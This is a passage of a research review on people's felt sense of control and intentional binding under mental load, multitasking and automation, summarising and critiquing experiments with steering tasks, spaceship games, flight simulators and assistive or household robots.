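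More noise and larger steering errors lowered the ratings. The fake feedback also affected how much control people felt, raising it after a win and lowering it after a loss, but noise had a considerably stronger effect. Wins and losses changed the ratings by nearly the same amount. Giersiepen and colleagues conclude that losses had the larger effect, but their test treated 10,000 resamplings of the data as separate observations, which can make even a trivial difference look reliable.

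When noise made the steering erratic, people did not rely more on the feedback, although cue integration predicts that they should. The two influences added up, which agrees with Dewey's result. This is evidence against the weighted average above, but it may not apply to mental load. Noise reduces a person's *actual* control, so someone who notices the mismatch and gives a low rating is making an accurate comparison, whereas load makes the comparison harder without changing actual control.

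With practice, people steered more accurately over the session at both levels of noise. When there was little noise, they also came to feel more in control, but when there was a lot, they gradually felt less in control even though their steering was improving.

People also used these cues differently. Those with more depressive symptoms lowered their ratings more when noise increased (a correlation of 0.42) and less after a loss (−0.33). Under heavy noise, people who generally attribute events to luck or outside forces felt more in control than others did. These results are exploratory and come from 48 mostly healthy people, too few to establish such differences reliably.

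### Effort and intentional binding

Ratings under load mostly go down or stay the same. Results for intentional binding are harder to reconcile.

Howard, Edwards and Bayliss (2016), in *Physical and mental effort disrupts the implicit sense of agency*, ran three experiments with about 35 people in each. Participants pressed the space bar, heard a tone 0.5 to 1.5 seconds later, and then held the bar down for as long as the gap had seemed to last. In comparison trials, a first tone replaced the key press. The comparison matters because mental and physical effort can change how time seems to pass in general, and that change should show up in both kinds of trial.

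In the first experiment, people stretched a weak or a strong exercise band with the arm that pressed the key. They underestimated the gap by less when the band was strong, but the effect was not clearly specific to their own actions. It appeared mainly in people who felt a big difference between the bands, and in the second half of the session, when the arm had presumably tired. In the second experiment, people stretched the band with the other arm. Effort reduced binding across the group, but made no difference when people heard two tones.

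In the third experiment, the most relevant to multitasking, people remembered two or eight letters while they judged the gap. Their memory accuracy was 92 percent with two letters and 72 percent with eight. Binding was weaker with eight letters, and the number of letters again didn't affect judgments in the trials with two tones. In a preliminary version with six letters, people underestimated the gap by 194 milliseconds under the higher load and 220 under the lower. Qu and colleagues later found a similar reduction in binding with the same numbers of letters.

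The results of the second and third experiments were only just statistically significant, and Howard and colleagues recommend larger samples. The comparison trials rule out a general change in the sense of time, but they leave other explanations open. Pressing a key to produce a tone differs from hearing two tones in causation as well as agency, so load may have weakened people's impression that the key press caused the tone, rather than their sense of agency.

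Demanet and colleagues (2013), in *Power to the will*, also had people stretch a band with the arm they weren't using, but found *stronger* binding with more effort. They suggested that the feeling of exertion is a sign that one is acting, an idea they traced to the French philosopher Maine de Biran in 1805. Howard's second experiment closely repeated theirs but got the opposite result. The main difference was that Demanet's participants reported the position of a clock hand and Howard's reproduced an interval, but nobody has explained why this should reverse the effect.

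Researchers also cite *Intention, attention and the temporal experience of action* (Haggard and Cole, 2007) as a contrary result, but they disagree about what it showed. Wen and colleagues report that binding was stronger when people divided their attention between the action and the tone, while Howard and colleagues report a stronger shift for whichever event people focused on. In both accounts, people were attending to parts of a single task and had no unrelated work, so the study provides little evidence about an operator who is also answering messages.

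### When harder trials raise felt control

Van den Bussche, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of cognitive effort on the sense of agency*, suspected that the timing of the effort explained these contradictions. Sudden effort might lower the sense of agency because people can't include it in their plan for the action, while effort they expect or have just made might raise it.

Two experiments tested this with a flanker task. People saw five digits and pressed the key for the middle one, which is easy for 22222 and harder for 33233 because the outer digits suggest the wrong key. A coloured circle appeared between 0.5 and 1.25 seconds later. In some blocks most trials were hard, so people could expect difficulty, while in others most were easy or the two types were equally common. In the first experiment, 60 people reproduced the interval before the circle appeared. In the second,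 another 58 rated from 1 to 9 how strongly they felt they had caused the circle to appear.

The timing explanation failed because people did not feel less agency on hard trials, or more on the trials that followed them. Binding was slightly stronger in blocks with mostly hard trials, but this could easily be chance, and there was no similar pattern in the ratings. In blocks where one kind of trial predominated, people gave slightly higher ratings on hard trials (5.64) than on easy ones (5.46), but this difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers pooled all the blocks. The difference was larger when people looked back at the end of a block (5.71 compared with 5.03), but the screen then listed the easy and hard trials separately, which may have prompted people to rate them differently.

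The experiment also probably didn't vary effort much. People were slower on hard trials, so the conflict was real, but they reported about the same effort in blocks of mostly hard trials as in blocks of mostly easy ones. Van den Bussche and colleagues acknowledge this. Its results apply more to resolving a brief conflict than to working under sustained load.

They offer two further explanations for why earlier flanker studies found lower ratings on hard trials. One is that those studies used delays of only 100 to 500 milliseconds, and with a longer wait people may stop feeling the conflict and instead feel pleased that they solved it. If so, the advantage of hard trials should grow with the delay. It didn't grow between 0.5 and 1.25 seconds, but the experiment included no shorter delays.

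The other explanation, which seems more promising, is that the studies worded their questions differently. Sidarus and Haggard (2016), in *Difficult action decisions reduce the sense of agency*, asked people how much *control* they felt, and hard trials lowered the ratings. Van den Bussche and colleagues and an earlier study asked whether people had *caused* the outcome, and both found higher agency with conflicting cues. An operator who has struggled to steer a robot round a corner may well feel both that they got it there and that they had little control over it. An experiment that asked the same people both questions would settle the matter fairly easily.

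### Effort that belongs to the task

Howard and colleagues proposed that an unrelated burden weakens agency, while effort spent on the task itself may strengthen it. This sounds plausible, since people learn something about their own part in a task by working on it, but not by remembering letters. Howard and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Barlas and Obhi in support, in which people showed stronger binding when they had more actions to choose from.

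But the rule has too many exceptions. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (2017) describes three experiments in which people had to coordinate continuously with a changing display. Making it harder to choose the right action lowered agency ratings in all three, even though that difficulty was part of the task.

| Experiment | What made it harder | Part of the task? | Measure | Effect of more difficulty |
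|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hon and colleagues | letters in memory | no | rating | lower |
| Wen and colleagues, no goal | digits in memory | no | rating | lower |
| Wen and colleagues, goal | digits in memory | no | rating | none |
| Howard and colleagues, third experiment | letters in memory | no | binding | weaker |
| Howard and colleagues, second experiment | band on the other arm | no | binding | weaker |
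| Demanet and colleagues | band on the other arm | no | binding | stronger |
| *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* | choosing the action | yes | rating | lower |
| Van den Bussche and colleagues | conflicting digits | yes | rating | slightly higher |
| Van den Bussche and colleagues | conflicting digits | yes | binding | none |

Unrelated memory tasks, which resemble multitasking most closely, gave the most consistent results. Having more to remember lowered ratings of control or weakened binding, except when people had a visible goal. The physical experiments gave conflicting results, and so did the ratings when the task itself was made harder.

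Binding may be the wrong measure for settling this. In both experiments by Van den Bussche and colleagues, as the delay before the circle grew from 0.5 to 1.25 seconds, agency ratings fell slightly but clearly, while binding increased about fivefold. Binding probably increased because people underestimate long intervals more than short ones, regardless of how responsible they feel for the circle.

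### Memory or attention

Even the memory experiments may not isolate the effect of memory load. Nezu and colleagues warn that adding a second task also changes how people divide their attention and what strategy they use, and may affect their arousal and mood. Someone rehearsing seven digits might look at the dot less often or press the keys less. They would then have less evidence of their control, even if they could still compare predictions with results as well as before. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people were still holding the digits in mind when they gave their ratings, so the load could have affected the ratings rather than the feeling of control.

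If operators lose their sense of control because their memory is full, writing the number down should restore it. If the cause is where they are looking, a note on a second screen could weaken their sense of control further. Researchers could separate the two causes by comparing the digit task with one that takes people's eyes off the dot but gives them nothing to remember.

The memory tasks in these experiments were also all verbal, while steering is mostly spatial. According to multiple resource theory, verbal and spatial tasks should interfere relatively little with each other. A spatial second task, such as reading a map or steering another robot, would probably lower felt control by more than the 0.38 points Wen and colleagues found.

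## How people judge their control over several tasks at once

Someone who steers two robots in turn might have a single feeling of control over the whole job or a separate feeling for each robot. An operator with only a single feeling could sense a loss of control without knowing which robot needed attention.

### An experiment with two spaceships

In *Sense of Control in Dynamic Multitasking*, Österdiekhoff, Heinrich and colleagues (2024) had 28 people play two games that ran at the same time on two monitors. In each game, a spaceship moved down the screen by itself while the player steered it left or right. Players earned points in one game by dodging asteroids and in the other by collecting them. They could see and steer only one ship at a time while the other kept flying, and they could switch whenever they liked by pressing the space bar.

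Each game could be easy or hard, depending on the number of asteroids, and the steering could be exact or noisy. When it was noisy, the computer added a random offset to every step left or right. Everyone played all eight combinations in random order, with three 47-second trials of each. After each set of three trials, players rated from 1 to 7 how much control they had felt over the ship in the collecting game, over the ship in the dodging game, and over both ships. The total points available were the same in easy and hard games, so players had no reason to favour one game for its points.

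The estimated changes in the ratings were:

| What changed | Control felt in dodging game | Control felt in collecting game |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging game harder | −0.82 | no clear effect |
| Collecting game harder | −0.54 | −0.68 |
| Steering noise added | −0.68 | −1.11 |

People evidently distinguished between the games when asked. But the questions named each game, so the ratings don't show whether people felt a separate sense of control over each game while playing or worked out two answers afterwards. Every rated trial also involved both games, so the experiment can't show how much control people lose when a second game is added.

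### How the ratings combine

The overall rating depended mainly on the other two. The fitted equation was:

overall = 0.215 + 0.422 × dodging + 0.473 × collecting

If someone rates their control of both games at 5, their predicted overall score is 0.215 + 2.110 + 2.365 = 4.69. Lowering only the collecting rating to 3 reduces the overall score to 3.74, while lowering only the dodging rating to 3 reduces it to 3.85. Österdiekhoff and colleagues conclude that the collecting game had more influence, but the margins of error for the two weights overlap (0.35 to 0.49 for dodging and 0.41 to 0.53 for collecting), so the difference may be due to chance.

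Points added no clear information once both ratings were in the equation. People may still have considered their results, since doing well in a game may already have raised the rating for that game.

The equation is close to a plain average. Ratings of 7 and 1 give an overall rating of 3.64, only slightly below the 3.80 for two ratings of 4, so someone who has completely lost control of one ship would feel about as much in control overall as someone with moderate control of both. If people averaged over twenty robots in the same way, a fall from 5 to 1 for one robot would lower the overall rating by only about 0.18 points, and a supervisor's overall sense of control would barely reflect the problem. This extrapolates a long way from an experiment with two games, however, and people may give extra weight to whichever task is going worst, which a linear equation can't show.

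Rating habits probably also explain part of the fit. The analysis pooled ratings across people, so those who give high numbers to everything make the three ratings look more closely related. Asking about control over "both spaceships" also likely leads people to average.

### When one game affects control over the other

Making the collecting game harder lowered people's sense of control over the dodging ship by 0.54 points. Relative to the length of the scale, this is almost twice the drop that Wen and colleagues found when they gave people more digits to remember. This larger drop fits the expectation that a spatial second task interferes with steering more than a verbal one does. Making the dodging game harder had no clear effect on people's sense of control over the collecting ship.

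Österdiekhoff and colleagues suggest that effects of the collecting game, which needed more key presses, carried over into the dodging game after a switch. A simpler explanation is that players may have reported less control because they had less. They spent between 50 and 70 percent of their time on the collecting game, depending on the combination, and the longer they stayed there, the longer the dodging ship flew unsteered.

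There may also be no spillover to explain, because the statistical model for the dodging ratings did not converge. Software fits a model like this by adjusting its estimates until no further adjustment improves the fit. It never reached that point here, so −0.54 and the other two numbers in the dodging column may not be the best estimates, and their margins of error are unreliable. Even at face value, the spillover was only just statistically significant, with a plausible range from −1.04 to −0.04. The model also grouped ratings by the points people had earned rather than by person, although each person gave eight ratings.

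The evidence for the one-way pattern is even weaker. One effect was statistically significant and the other was not, but this doesn't establish that the two effects differ, and the published analysis includes no direct comparison. The spillover is plausible, but so far there is little evidence for it. The data are public, so somebody could refit the model with ratings grouped by person.

### Felt control and the decision to switch

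Österdiekhoff and colleagues found no clear relation between overall felt control and the number of switches or the time spent on each game. They had expected one, because if people use their sense of control to regulate what they do, it should affect how they divide their attention. Higher point totals did go with more switching (a correlation of 0.43) and more time on the collecting game (0.44). It is unclear whether points influenced switching, because switching at the right moments also earns points. But reward can influence switching in simpler laboratory tasks. In *How Sequentially Changing Reward Prospect Modulates Meta-control*, Fröber and Dreisbach (2020) found that people became more flexible when the reward on offer increased.

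Felt control over the collecting ship correlated weakly with switching, at 0.16. The reported p-value of 0.020 is correct only if all 224 scores, eight from each of 28 people, are independent. With only 28 independent observations, a correlation that small could easily be chance. The ratings were also too infrequent to establish whether felt control and switching are related, because each one covered 141 seconds of play, in which a player could have lost control, switched and recovered several times.

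Other theories of voluntary task switching do not involve a feeling of control. The simplest is that people return to whichever task they have neglected longest. Another, summarised in *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?* (2024), is that they leave a task when it no longer yields enough for the time they put in. Christopher Wickens's strategic task overload management model, which *Time Sharing Between Robotics and Process Control* tested, predicts that overloaded people switch to tasks that are important, interesting, conspicuous and easy. It also predicts that they are less likely to leave a difficult task once they have started it. An operator might therefore stay too long with one robot during a difficult manoeuvre.

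People also seem to plan ahead. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning as a Model of Human Task Interleaving* (Gebhardt, Oulasvirta and Hilliges, 2020) analysed data from 211 people who earned money by dividing limited time among six reading, typing, arithmetic and picture-matching tasks. Its model learns the long-run value of continuing each task and subtracts a penalty for switching. The model predicted the next task correctly 51 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for a model that considered only the next step and 22 percent for random choice. It was no better than the next-step model at predicting the order of tasks. The tasks also stayed paused in browser tabs until people returned to them, whereas robots keep operating while unattended.

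Jokinen, Ebel and Kujala (2025), in *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control*, modelled a task that doesn't wait. Their simulated driver searches a display in the car while estimating from memory where the car is on the road. With each tenth of a second of not looking, the estimate gets less certain:

new uncertainty = √(old uncertainty² + movement noise² + timing noise²)

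If the noise is constant and the driver starts out certain, uncertainty doubles when a glance away from the road lasts four times as long. As uncertainty grows, the expected value of the driving task falls, until looking back at the road is worth more than continuing the search. When the car keeps itself in the lane, the value falls more slowly and the driver looks away for longer. Data recorded in 2022 and 2023 from more than 100 Mercedes test cars showed the same pattern, although the model predicted a somewhat larger effect of lane-keeping than the data showed.

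### A formula for moment-to-moment control

*Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning* (Österdiekhoff, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the spaceship researchers, represents the sense of control as a number that changes during a task. The researchers trained software agents to play two collecting games at once. Each ship had its own agent, and every five steps a third agent, the "meta-agent", chose which of the two could see and steer. The other ship flew straight on.

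The formula has two parts. Prediction error, taken from the comparator model, measures how far the ship ended up from where the agent predicted:

prediction error = tanh(0.5 × distance)

The tanh function keeps the result between 0 and 1. Need for control measures how much steering matters at that moment. The agent simulates the next stretch of the game twice, once with skilled steering and once with none, and compares the rewards, giving more weight to those that come sooner:

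need for control = (reward with steering − reward without) / 100, up to a maximum of 1

The sense of control is 1 minus the average of the prediction error and the need to steer. Suppose the ship lands two squares from its predicted position, which gives an error of 0.76, and steering would gain 40 points, which gives a need of 0.40. The sense of control is then 1 − (0.76 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.42.

The agent can't calculate its sense of control for the game it isn't watching, so it takes the last value and subtracts 0.1 at each step. If the value was 0.80 when the agent left that game, the estimate falls to 0.40 after four steps. If the watched game is still at 0.42, the unwatched game now has the lower value. In training, the meta-agent received 1 point for choosing the game with the lower sense of control and lost 1 point for choosing the other, so it learned to attend to the game with the lower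 value rather than switch at a fixed threshold.

With two easy games and no steering noise, the agents collected these shares of the asteroids:

| How the meta-agent used the sense of control | Share collected |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.70 |
| As information only | 0.52 |
| As training reward only | 0.68 |
| As both | 0.82 |

The full version also did better than the version without a sense of control in nearly all of the other nine combinations of difficulty and noise. Its advantage shrank when hard games were also noisy, because both parts of the formula were then high most of the time. The sense of control therefore stayed low and was little help in telling which game was more urgent. In some of these conditions, an agent that switched at every opportunity did about as well.

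The full version had little to discover, since it could see two numbers and earned a reward for picking the lower one. The results support the rule itself, which works well in this game. The agent also knew the exact rules of movement and could consult a trained player to work out its need for control.

### How well the formula describes people

The agent outperformed 23 people who played the same pairs of games, and it switched between the games more often, averaging 24 to 55 switches per trial compared with 16 to 23 for people. Unlike the agent, people need a moment to reorient after a switch. They also had only two trials in each condition.

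The agent and people differed more clearly during stretches without asteroids. With nothing to collect and no noise, the watched game scores a perfect 1, so the unwatched game always scores lower and the agent switches at every opportunity. People showed no clear increase in switching during these stretches. Both people and the agent tended to switch when fewer asteroids were visible, though the numbers varied a lot.

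This second experiment compared people's performance and switching with the agent's, but did not compare their ratings of control with the formula, so it is weak evidence about what people feel. The need-for-control part seems especially doubtful as a description of a feeling, because it lowers the score whenever there is a lot to do, even for someone doing all of it perfectly. Modirshanechi (2025) instead defines the sense of control as readiness to reach whatever goal comes up next. A responsive robot in a busy street could score low on the formula and high on Modirshanechi's definition.

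### Supervising machines that act unobserved

The spaceship games resemble remote supervision in that events continue while nobody is looking. Operators who handle two robots could probably also say which one they feel less in control of, and asking them this may be more useful than asking how in control they feel overall. The agents' rule makes sense for these operators too, since a robot needs attention if it behaves unexpectedly, if its next few seconds depend on the operator, or if the operator hasn't checked it for a while.

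The fixed loss of 0.1 per step doesn't apply to delivery robots. An unattended spaceship flies straight on and collects only what is in its path, whereas a delivery robot steers itself round obstacles. The robot's rating should fall slowly on an empty pavement and quickly near a building site. Jokinen and colleagues' model comes closer to this, because the value of the unwatched task falls at a rate that depends on speed and automation. A designer could similarly set each robot's rate from its neglect time, which is how long it can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable.

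It's also unclear whether people's sense of control over a machine declines while they aren't watching it. The agent's value falls because the researchers programmed it to. An operator who last saw a robot moving smoothly might still feel in control of it ten minutes later, especially if the robot is reliable. To find out, researchers would have to ask people about the unwatched machine at different times after they last looked at it.

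Another option is to have the system decide when the operator switches tasks. In *Supporting Task Switching with Reinforcement Learning*, Lingler, Talypova and colleagues (2024) built a system that automatically switched people between two balancing tasks. People performed better and reported a lower workload than when they chose when to switch, even though the system switched more often and at harder moments. But an operator who can't choose when to switch has lost one of the decisions they still had, and could well feel less in control despite performing better.

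## How automation changes the feeling of control

Most automation takes decisions away from people but may also improve the results, which should have opposite effects on how much control they feel. If software chooses a delivery robot's route around a building site, the operator causes less of what happens and should feel less in control. But if the robot then gets around the site more reliably, people who judge their control by results should feel more in control. Automation may also free attention by giving people less to do, which might raise their control ratings, since having more to remember lowered ratings in some experiments.

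### Taking over the steps of a decision

The best-known evidence that automation lowers felt control comes from a flight simulator. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory keep an aircraft clear of other traffic. None had particular expertise in flying. The computer always detected the conflict and circled the other aircraft in red. The remaining three steps fell to the person or the computer, depending on the level of automation:

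| Level | Choosing a new heading | Setting it with a scroll wheel | Pressing the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | person | person | person |
| 2 | computer | person | person |
| 3 | computer | computer | person |
| 4 | computer | computer | computer |

A message appeared 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later to report whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated how long the message had taken to appear. After nine trials at one level of automation, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step the computer took over, the ratings fell and the estimated delays grew longer, which means intentional binding weakened.

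The binding result at level 4 is hard to interpret because people pressed no button and had to judge the delay from a light and a sound. The other three levels can be compared more fairly because people pressed the same button in each. They still felt a longer delay when the computer had chosen the heading, and an even longer one when it had also set the heading. The feeling of control therefore seems to depend on the earlier steps as well as the final press. An operator who only approves routes that software has chosen and entered might feel little control over them, even though no robot moves without the operator's approval.

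Effort doesn't seem to explain the result. Effort weakened binding in the experiments by Howard and colleagues, but here binding was strongest when people did all three steps themselves, even though choosing and setting a heading presumably takes more effort than pressing a button.

Berberian and colleagues also report that binding and ratings correlated within each person, at −0.84 on average, and take this as support for using binding to measure agency. But each correlation rests on only four points, one for each level of automation, and any two things that change steadily with automation would correlate about as strongly. Automation made no clear difference to binding at the shortest delay, where binding is usually strongest. After seeing this result, Berberian and colleagues suggested that the delays at which binding occurs may vary with the task.

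In this task, automation had little chance to raise people's sense of control. They acted once per conflict and then waited for a message, so they couldn't watch the computer improve what they were doing.

### Ignoring mistaken commands

In the 2015 experiment by Wen and colleagues, people could see their results improve. Seventeen students steered a moving dot to a square in a corner of the screen as quickly as possible, using the left and right keys. In half the trials the computer carried out every command. In the other half, it ignored commands that would turn the dot away from the square, provided the dot was already heading roughly towards it. Students rated their control from 1 to 9 after each trial. The effect of the help depended on how quickly the dot responded to the keys:

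| Delay before the dot responded | Commands ignored | Time to reach the square | Felt control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | no clear change | no clear change |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | shorter | higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | shorter | higher |

In this experiment, the help reduced the students' actual control but made them feel more in control at the two longer delays. With the help switched on, about 42 percent of their inputs had no effect, and only one student noticed that many commands did nothing while the dot was heading for the square. In a statistical model of the ratings, the help raised felt control entirely by improving performance.

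Wen and colleagues argue that at 100 milliseconds the students could reliably compare each command with the dot's response, so performance affected their ratings less. If so, the ratings should have fallen, because nearly a third of the students' commands did nothing and they reached the square no faster, but the ratings stayed the same. Perhaps the students overlooked the lost commands even at the shortest delay, or didn't mind losing commands they would have had to correct anyway.

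If control means getting what one wants, rather than having every command obeyed, the students' actual control arguably increased, since they wanted to reach the square and the help got them there sooner. The difference matters once the person and the software disagree. For example, the operator of a delivery robot that ignores any command to leave the pavement might feel fully in control for weeks, until scaffolding blocks the pavement and the only way past is a short detour on the road.

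People can feel in control even when their input has no effect and their results don't improve. In *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, Nakashima and Kumada (2022) had 24 people press a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. Participants knew that the computer would often stop the circle regardless of the key, as it did in 90 of the 105 trials in each block. They still rated their control over these automatic stops at 5.82 out of 10, compared with 6.80 when the key worked. When the circle flashed as they pressed the key, the rating for automatic stops rose to 6.08, although the circle stopped no closer to the goal. Flashes at random moments lowered the rating.

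Participants couldn't be certain which stops were automatic, so a middling rating may have been a sensible guess. The flash gave no information about who had stopped the circle, but it still raised their ratings slightly. In a second experiment, flashing a separate square at the key press did not raise ratings. An interface that confirms each command might therefore make an operator feel more in control of a robot only if the signal seems to come from the robot.

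Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian (2022) suggest in *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* that illusions of control could keep operators engaged, but acknowledge that creating them raises ethical questions. Such illusions also carry a practical risk, since an operator who doesn't know that a button does nothing may keep pressing it instead of calling for help.

### How much help people can take credit for

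Wen and colleagues only switched the help on or off. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied its strength in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor in the middle of a moving bar, and the computer removed a fixed share of their error:

distance shown = (1 − automation) × distance from the joystick alone

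If someone's own steering would have left the cursor 100 pixels from the middle, it appeared 67 pixels away at 33 percent automation and 10 pixels away at 90 percent. At 100 percent it followed the bar perfectly, whatever the person did. Negative levels made the error larger. Participants knew nothing about the help, and the cursor vanished if they stopped moving it for more than a second. After each trial they rated both their control and their performance from 1 to 7. Compared with fully manual control, the ratings changed as follows:

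| Automation | Felt control | Rated performance |
|---|---|---|
| −66% | lower | lower |
| −33% | no clear difference | lower |
| 33% | higher | higher |
| 66% | no clear difference | higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | no clear difference | higher |
| 95% | lower | higher |
| 100% | lower | higher |

In Ueda and colleagues' comparisons, felt control was clearly above the manual level only at 33 percent automation. It then stayed near the manual level up to 90 percent and was clearly below it from 95 percent. These results support a more modest claim than their conclusion that automation increased felt control until it exceeded 90 percent. The level at which felt control peaks is also uncertain, because one group of people completed the levels up to 66 percent and another group completed those from 80 percent.

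The proposed explanation is that people predict roughly where the joystick will put the cursor, and feel responsible when the result is a little better than predicted but not when it is far better. This fits the ratings at the highest levels of automation, where people thought the task was going very well but felt less in control.

The result at 90 percent automation may matter more for safety. People's joystick movements strayed further from the bar as automation increased, probably because the screen hardly showed their errors. At 90 percent they felt about as much in control as they did without help, but if the help had suddenly stopped, the cursor would have jumped away from where it should be. Someone taking over from a steering aid could have the same problem without first feeling any loss of control that might alert them to it.

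In *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability*, Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023) use Ueda's curve to reconcile the earlier results. They argue that moderate help raises felt control by improving performance, while very strong help lowers it. However, the two studies' levels of automation don't belong on one scale, because the computer in the flight simulator took over whole steps, whereas Ueda's participants kept steering at every level and the computer reduced their errors. Felt control could depend on the kind of help as much as on the amount.

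Letting people keep steering does not always protect their sense of control either. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) had 24 people guide a real robot arm to a small can. The arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, but its direction blended their command with the robot's, as in the experiment by Pan and colleagues. As the robot's share rose from 0 to 100 percent, the arm took shorter paths and people felt less agency, with no sign that agency rose at moderate levels.

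People tended to feel more agency when the arm took a longer path (correlation 0.52). The robot's share of control affected both path length and agency, so the correlation doesn't show that efficiency itself lowers the sense of agency. The calculation also treats the 120 trials as independent, although they came from only 24 people.

It isn't clear why help lowered the ratings here and not in Ueda's experiment. Collier's participants had learned how the blending worked, and after each pair of attempts they had to say which one had involved more help, so they were probably looking for the robot's influence. But knowing about help doesn't always remove its benefit. Ueda and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which assistance raised felt control in people who had been told about it, and Collier and colleagues cite similar findings for other systems, including braking assistance in cars. A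 better explanation may be that a shorter path doesn't feel like success to someone who would have reached the can anyway, whereas reducing the error was the whole aim of Ueda's task.

Feeling less agency didn't make people reject the help. When Collier's participants could set the robot's share with a dial, they kept it near 100 percent in about 20 percent of trials and at zero in only 5 percent. In just over half the trials it stayed near the starting position of 50 percent, which may mean that many people left the dial alone.

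### Household robots

When a robot carries out whole tasks, people can feel less in control and still prefer the robot to decide. In *How does peoples’ perception of control depend on the criticality* (2019), Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues invited 50 people to the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a typical British home fitted out for research. Each person did four tasks with a mobile robot called Sunflower, once making the decisions themselves and once leaving them to the robot.

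| Task | When the person decided | When the robot decided | Preferred the robot to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Lego figure | asked for each new instruction | showed it when the person seemed ready | 20% |
| Booking a blood test | chose the appointment | chose the appointment | 12% |
| Dancing | had the robot copy each step | answered with a different step | 26% |
| Carrying biscuits | guided the robot with spoken commands | went to the living room by itself | 78% |

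People felt more in control of every task when they made the decisions. For three of the tasks, more people preferred to decide than to leave the decision to the robot, and some felt treated like children when the robot chose their appointment. But most were happy to give up control when the task was guiding a robot through a house by saying "left", "right" and "stop". Several said that the robot was faster by itself and took less effort.

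Sunflower found its own way around the house, but it couldn't recognise speech or gestures, so an experimenter in another room controlled its messages, tray and dance movements. Some participants guessed this during the biscuit task. The study shows how people responded to a robot that seemed to make decisions, but it didn't test how well a 2019 robot could make them.

Chanseau and colleagues expected people to want a robot to have less autonomy when a task was critical, meaning important to do safely and correctly. Participants rated the blood test and the biscuits as the most critical tasks, yet most wanted to make the decisions in one and leave them to the robot in the other. Across participants, criticality ratings also did not predict which version people preferred.

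Risk mattered more in *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 21 people aged 18 to 34. Respondents mostly favoured autonomous robots for low-risk chores such as fetching the mail, but overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot when it was fetching medication or preparing a snack for a child with allergies. This is compatible with the Hertfordshire finding, because the worst that could happen there was broken biscuits. The survey's respondents also only had to imagine controlling a robot, which takes no effort, whereas the people in the Robot House had just spent several minutes giving directions.

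Yang and colleagues also asked how much agency people would feel with four versions of the same robot, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their statistical model of the answers was:

rating = 3.37 − 0.87 if the robot acts by itself − 2.00 if a third party programs or operates it + 0.98 if both

A robot scores 3.4 when the user operates it by remote control and 2.5 when it acts by itself as the user taught it. It scores 1.5 when it runs its manufacturer's program and 1.4 when an outside professional operates it. Acting autonomously lowers the rating by 0.87 points if the user would otherwise operate the robot, but makes almost no difference if an outside professional would. People seem to mind a robot acting by itself less than they mind someone else deciding how it acts.

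The descriptions differed in other ways too. The user could take over the robot they had taught whenever its behaviour was unsatisfactory, while the fully autonomous one might start chores without asking. These details, rather than who wrote the program, may explain some of the difference between the scores of 2.5 and 1.5. The six questions covered free will and responsibility as well as control, so the score measures more than felt control.

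### Robots that disobey for a good reason

Software that overrides a person can still give them what they wanted, or something better. Woźniak, De Tommaso and colleagues (2026) studied this in four online experiments, reported in *The Influence of Robot Autonomy on Sense of Control and Trust*. Participants told an on-screen robot which box to collect, each worth a certain number of points. Some robots could disobey. When they disobeyed, a "helpful" robot took a box worth more to the participant, while a "same-outcome" robot took a different box worth the same.

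People felt more in control with the same-outcome robot in the first two experiments, but with the helpful one in the last two. The first two also included a robot that always obeyed and one that behaved randomly. With an obedient robot for comparison, people may have judged each robot by how closely it followed their instructions, and the same-outcome robot at least delivered the number of points they had asked for. Without that comparison, they may have judged the robots by how well they themselves did. The last two experiments also distinguished between help that avoided losses and help that brought extra gains, so the change in comparison robots may not be the only cause.

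These results make it risky to compare control ratings from different experiments. If the ranking of two robots can reverse when the other robots change, a rating of 5 for one system and 4 for another is weak evidence that people feel more control over the first, unless the same people rated both under the same conditions.

People generally trusted helpful robots more than same-outcome robots, except when the helpful robots' attempts to avoid losses were unreliable. But trust was unrelated to how much control people felt, so an employer can't assume that operators who trust a fleet of robots feel in control of it.

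### Sharing control during a second task

None of these experiments tested whether automation preserves people's sense of control when they have something else to do. *Sharing but Not Caring* (Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It reports two studies of a simulated telepresence robot, which lets a remote user look around through its camera. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and travelled through a forest with pools of toxic waste. The robot drove itself towards a fixed goal but couldn't detect the pools, so participants had to steer it around them, with a one-second delay on the controls.

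Every participant used two methods to control the robot. With *control switching*, the robot drove itself until the person pressed a button and steered it directly. With *shared control*, the robot always drove itself, and the person could ask it to shift its path left or right. The software then planned a new route that favoured that side and avoided known obstacles. Shared control should leave people more attention for other things, because they make one adjustment instead of steering through the whole manoeuvre.

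In the first study, people only had to navigate. In the second, they also watched for animals and reported each one by scrolling through pictures to find a match. Each study had 20 participants in the final analysis, and nobody took part in both.

| | Shared control | Control switching |
|---|---|---|
| Felt control, navigation only | 5.3 | 5.1 |
| Felt control, with animal-spotting | 5.45 | 5.65 |
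| Workload (NASA-TLX), navigation only | 48.5 | 50.9 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX), with animal-spotting | 50.6 | 50.3 |

Neither felt control nor workload differed clearly between the methods in either study. For felt control, the data were about five times as likely if the methods did not differ as they were under the alternative Kalliokoski and colleagues tested. That alternative gave half its weight to differences of more than one standard deviation, so the result is good evidence against a large difference, but a small one is still possible.

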